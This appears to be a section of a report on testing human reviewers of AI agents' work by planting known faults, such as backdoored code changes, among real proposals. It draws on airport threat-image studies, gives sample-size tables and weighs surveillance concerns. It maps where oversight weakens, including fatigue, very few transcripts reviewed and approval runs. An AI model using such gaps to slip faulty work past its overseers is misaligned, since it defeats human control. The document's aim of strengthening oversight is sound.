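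The fake weapons in the baggage studies came from a system called threat image projection. At the European airport in Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), the software added a fake weapon to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added a fake weapon. If it had, the screener examines the same bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who misses a fake weapon gets a message about it. In an early American version, described in Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), the conveyor belt also stopped.

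Airports and authorities often add up each screener's results over six months. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of the planted images need extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise people for their scores.

The scores help predict whether screeners will find real threats. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real one. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

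Some planted images are too easy to spot because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 of them, and about a third showed a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The proportion was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had used a bag. The effect on scores seems to be small. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that threats lying at an odd angle were easier to spot, and estimated that removing this flaw would raise the miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners might also learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons, which would be a worse problem.

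### Planting faults among AI proposals

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI companies to test their own reviewers. A company would hide known flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and report the share that got past both the automated monitors and the people behind them. It would also slip flawed proposals into major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, and count how many of those proposals people overrode. Pistillo and colleagues say outsiders have tested some of the monitors like this, but nobody has published such a test of the people. Anthropic's experiment, which included one fake command per session, used paid testers, not the company's own safety reviewers.

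A planted fault must do no damage if a reviewer approves it. For a shell command, the software can change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did, and then show the reviewer the real command to decide on. A faulty code change can sit in a copy of the project that nobody can merge into the real one, and a faulty benefit decision can concern an invented applicant. A separate block should also stop the item from taking effect, in case its test label gets lost. The organisation should keep reviewers' decisions on planted faults out of the agent's training data.

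A planted fault has to resemble the ones the agent really makes, which is surprisingly hard to achieve. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the models found the errors easily. Better errors often came from deleting something the reader needed, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The equivalent in a code change might be a missing permission check, and in a series of commands, a missing backup.

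Some errors planted to test reviewers turn out not to be errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 of the scores that an AI system had given to teaching videos, but had to exclude 8 because the experts' view was unclear or the video alone couldn't settle the matter. If they had kept all 34, an expert who caught every genuine error could have appeared to miss 24% of the planted ones. The 12 experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. There was a 77% chance that they agreed less with an altered score than with a sound one, even though each alteration moved the score by at least two points on a five-point scale.

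*Tampered ML* (2026) has a good procedure for removing bad test items. Experts compare the sound and faulty versions side by side and choose the better one before learning what the fault is. Then they judge whether the fault was fair and consequential. Scoring also needs care, because a reviewer can reject a faulty proposal for an unrelated reason. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) planted 36 errors in an agent-written research paper and asked reviewers to locate and explain each one.

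Planting faulty proposals also changes the work it measures. If 5 of 1,000 proposals are faulty and the company adds 20 planted ones, the prevalence rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. This may help reviewers catch the real faults, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Airports plant threat images partly for this reason. Reviewers will probably also raise more false alarms, because people report targets more readily when they are common. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists better vigilance among the benefits, but QinetiQ is a contractor that supplies the threat items. The study by Buser and colleagues can't confirm that benefit, because every screener saw planted images.

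If planting keeps people alert, the measured detection rate holds only while the planting continues. Reviewers may also start to treat every alarming proposal as a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software tells them it added nothing to the X-ray image. They say that covert tests with real items help to prevent this. A company could run its own covert tests by having an agent attempt something harmful in an isolated copy of its systems.

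### How many planted items does it take?

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted faults in the first ten minutes of their sessions and 65% in the last ten. The number of planted items needed in each group to show that the difference is real is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

where p and q are the two detection rates and m is their average. The 1.96 keeps the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing one that does. For 80% and 65%, n is 138, so the company needs 276 planted items altogether.

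The next table assumes that each reviewer sees two planted items a day, one early in a session and one late in another.

| Late detection rate (early rate 80%) | Items in each group | Working days, one reviewer | Working days, team of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39 | 39 | 6 |
| 65% | 138 | 138 | 20 |
| 70% | 294 | 294 | 42 |
| 75% | 1,094 | 1,094 | 157 |

For one reviewer, confirming a fall from 80% to 65% takes more than six months, by which time the agent, the prompts and the reviewer's experience will all have changed. Pooling results from the seven reviewers on the sample roster shortens this to a month. The pooled results show whether sessions are too long for the team as a whole, but not which reviewers are struggling. Planting more items would also give faster results. Each person on that roster handles 180 proposals a day, so the airport's rate of 2.9% would mean about five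 planted items a day, and confirming the same fall for one reviewer would take about 55 days.

Even pooling may not be enough when reviewers check very few items. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic look at around 50 transcripts of agents' work a week, out of roughly 100,000 that the monitors flag. If 3% of those 50 were planted, collecting 276 planted items would take about three and a half years.

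The comparison is fair only if items are placed early or late at random, since the late ones might otherwise be harder. It's also better to plant at most one item per session, because a reviewer who has just learned that they missed a test will probably be more careful for a while. As with the mammogram readers, the result may understate the decline if tired reviewers stop early.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed item could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. These responses need very different amounts of evidence. If two faults are planted each day, a reviewer who steadily catches 80% of them will still miss at least one on 36% of days. An extra ten-minute break on those days does little harm, but retraining the reviewer each time would be excessive. Even after a month in which the reviewer caught 32 of 40 planted faults, their true detection rate could be from about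 65% to 90%.

Ranking reviewers against each other takes even more data. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. In the airport data, a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 planted images per screener, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481, or about a year's worth at two a day. The number of images needed grew over the four years because detection rose towards 90% and screeners' scores became more alike. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

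### Signals that need no planted items

Most review software already records how long reviewers take and what they decide. These records take little effort to collect and cover every proposal, but every pattern in them could have a cause other than worsening review.

| Possible sign of slipping | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| Less time per item | Practice, simpler proposals or a clearer display |
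| Long runs of approvals | A better agent, or chance |
| Shorter comments | Less to object to, or discussion that has moved elsewhere |
| A change in disagreement with a second reviewer | A different mix of cases, or a change in the second reviewer |
| More faults found later | More faulty proposals, or people looking harder for faults |

Time per item is most useful at the extremes. Nobody can read a 60-line script in one second, but a fall from 40 seconds to 30 could just be practice, and mammogram readers sped up without any clear loss of detection. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviewers still take longer when the agent's actions are more complex, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Both checks are better than average review time, because a practised reviewer should speed up mainly on the easy items. But requests for information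 would also fall if the prompts included more detail, even if reviewers were just as careful.

A long run of approvals is weak evidence that a reviewer is slipping. If a careful reviewer approves 97% of proposals, about a third of their 36-item sessions will contain no rejections. A drop in comments is no better as evidence, since reviewers also write less when the proposals improve.

When a reviewer slips, their rate of disagreement with a second reviewer can rise or fall. Suppose two reviewers, like the fresh one in the first example, each catch 80% of faults and wrongly reject 10% of sound proposals, and 5% of proposals are faulty. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 19% of proposals. If one becomes reluctant to reject, catching 65% of faults and wrongly rejecting 4% of sound proposals, disagreement falls to about 15%. If both do, it falls to about 10%, which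 a manager might mistake for good consistency. If one reviewer instead gets worse at telling faulty proposals from sound ones, disagreement rises to about 24%. So somebody has to look at the disputed cases and decide who was right.

Faults found later are useful evidence because they are real, but they arrive late, and a company that never looks for them will find few. It could have experts re-examine a random sample of approved proposals, but this takes far more work than planting faults. In the same example, about 1.2% of the fresh reviewer's approvals are faulty, compared with 1.9% of the reluctant reviewer's. To tell the two reviewers apart with the same confidence as before, experts would have to check about 4,400 approvals from each and find every fault in them, whereas 138 planted items per reviewer would be enough.

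These signals are therefore most useful for deciding where to look. If a team's review times suddenly stop varying with the risk of the proposal, that is a good reason to plant more items that week.

### Do physiological measures predict missed faults?

Cameras and smartwatches could in principle warn of a lapse before the reviewer misses anything, but the results so far are discouraging. Readers' blinks lengthened over a session of tomosynthesis images, although their accuracy did not change significantly. In the coding experiment with hidden faults, smartwatch readings suggested that participants' arousal was falling while they were getting better at finding the faults. An alarm triggered by low arousal would have interrupted them while they were improving.

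Planted faults would allow a fairer test of whether these readings predict misses. A company could record blinks or arousal in the minute before each planted fault, then compare the readings for faults that reviewers caught with those for faults they missed. The comparison should be within each person, because some people blink slowly even when wide awake, and at similar points in the session, because blinks and misses may both change over time for separate reasons. If reviewers caught 80% of planted faults when their readings looked normal and 70% when their readings suggested tiredness, confirming the difference would take about 294 planted faults in each state. Until someone runs this test, a reading is at most a reason to offer a break.

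### Objections to testing and monitoring reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, but they concede that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target.

Reviewers who discover secret tests may stop trusting their employer. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling them how often tests appear and who sees the results, without revealing which items are tests. The screeners in the airport study, for example, knew that the software was monitoring them. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate everyday detection. But if the tests never stop and nobody can recognise them, any extra care should extend to the real proposals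 too.

It is harder to stop reviewers from gaming the planted items. They can learn to recognise them, warn each other about them, or reject anything slightly odd. New and realistic items help against the first two tactics, but the company also has to measure false alarms to detect the third. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a set of checked-luggage images in which each bag appeared both with and without a bomb, so a screener who flagged everything would do badly on the harmless versions. A team reviewing commands could plant similar pairs, such as a deletion inside the project folder and one outside it, and show them to different reviewers.

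Employers are most likely to do harm by putting pressure on reviewers. Someone who could lose pay over a missed test will reject more and take longer, or look for another job. An employer who punished people based on two planted items a day would also often be punishing bad luck. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. In the last six months of their data, 82% of screeners had seen too few planted images to reach that level, and none had seen enough for 0.9.

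It would be safer to show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer, give managers the team's totals and delete the details after an agreed time. This makes it harder to spot one person who has stopped reading altogether, but decisions made in a second or two would probably still reveal that.

Reviewers could also fairly object to being blamed for a low test score when nobody could do the job well, for example because the queue allows five seconds for a decision that takes forty. The company should check that reviewers have enough time before it plants test cases, and when a team's detection rate falls, it should change the workload before it questions the reviewers.
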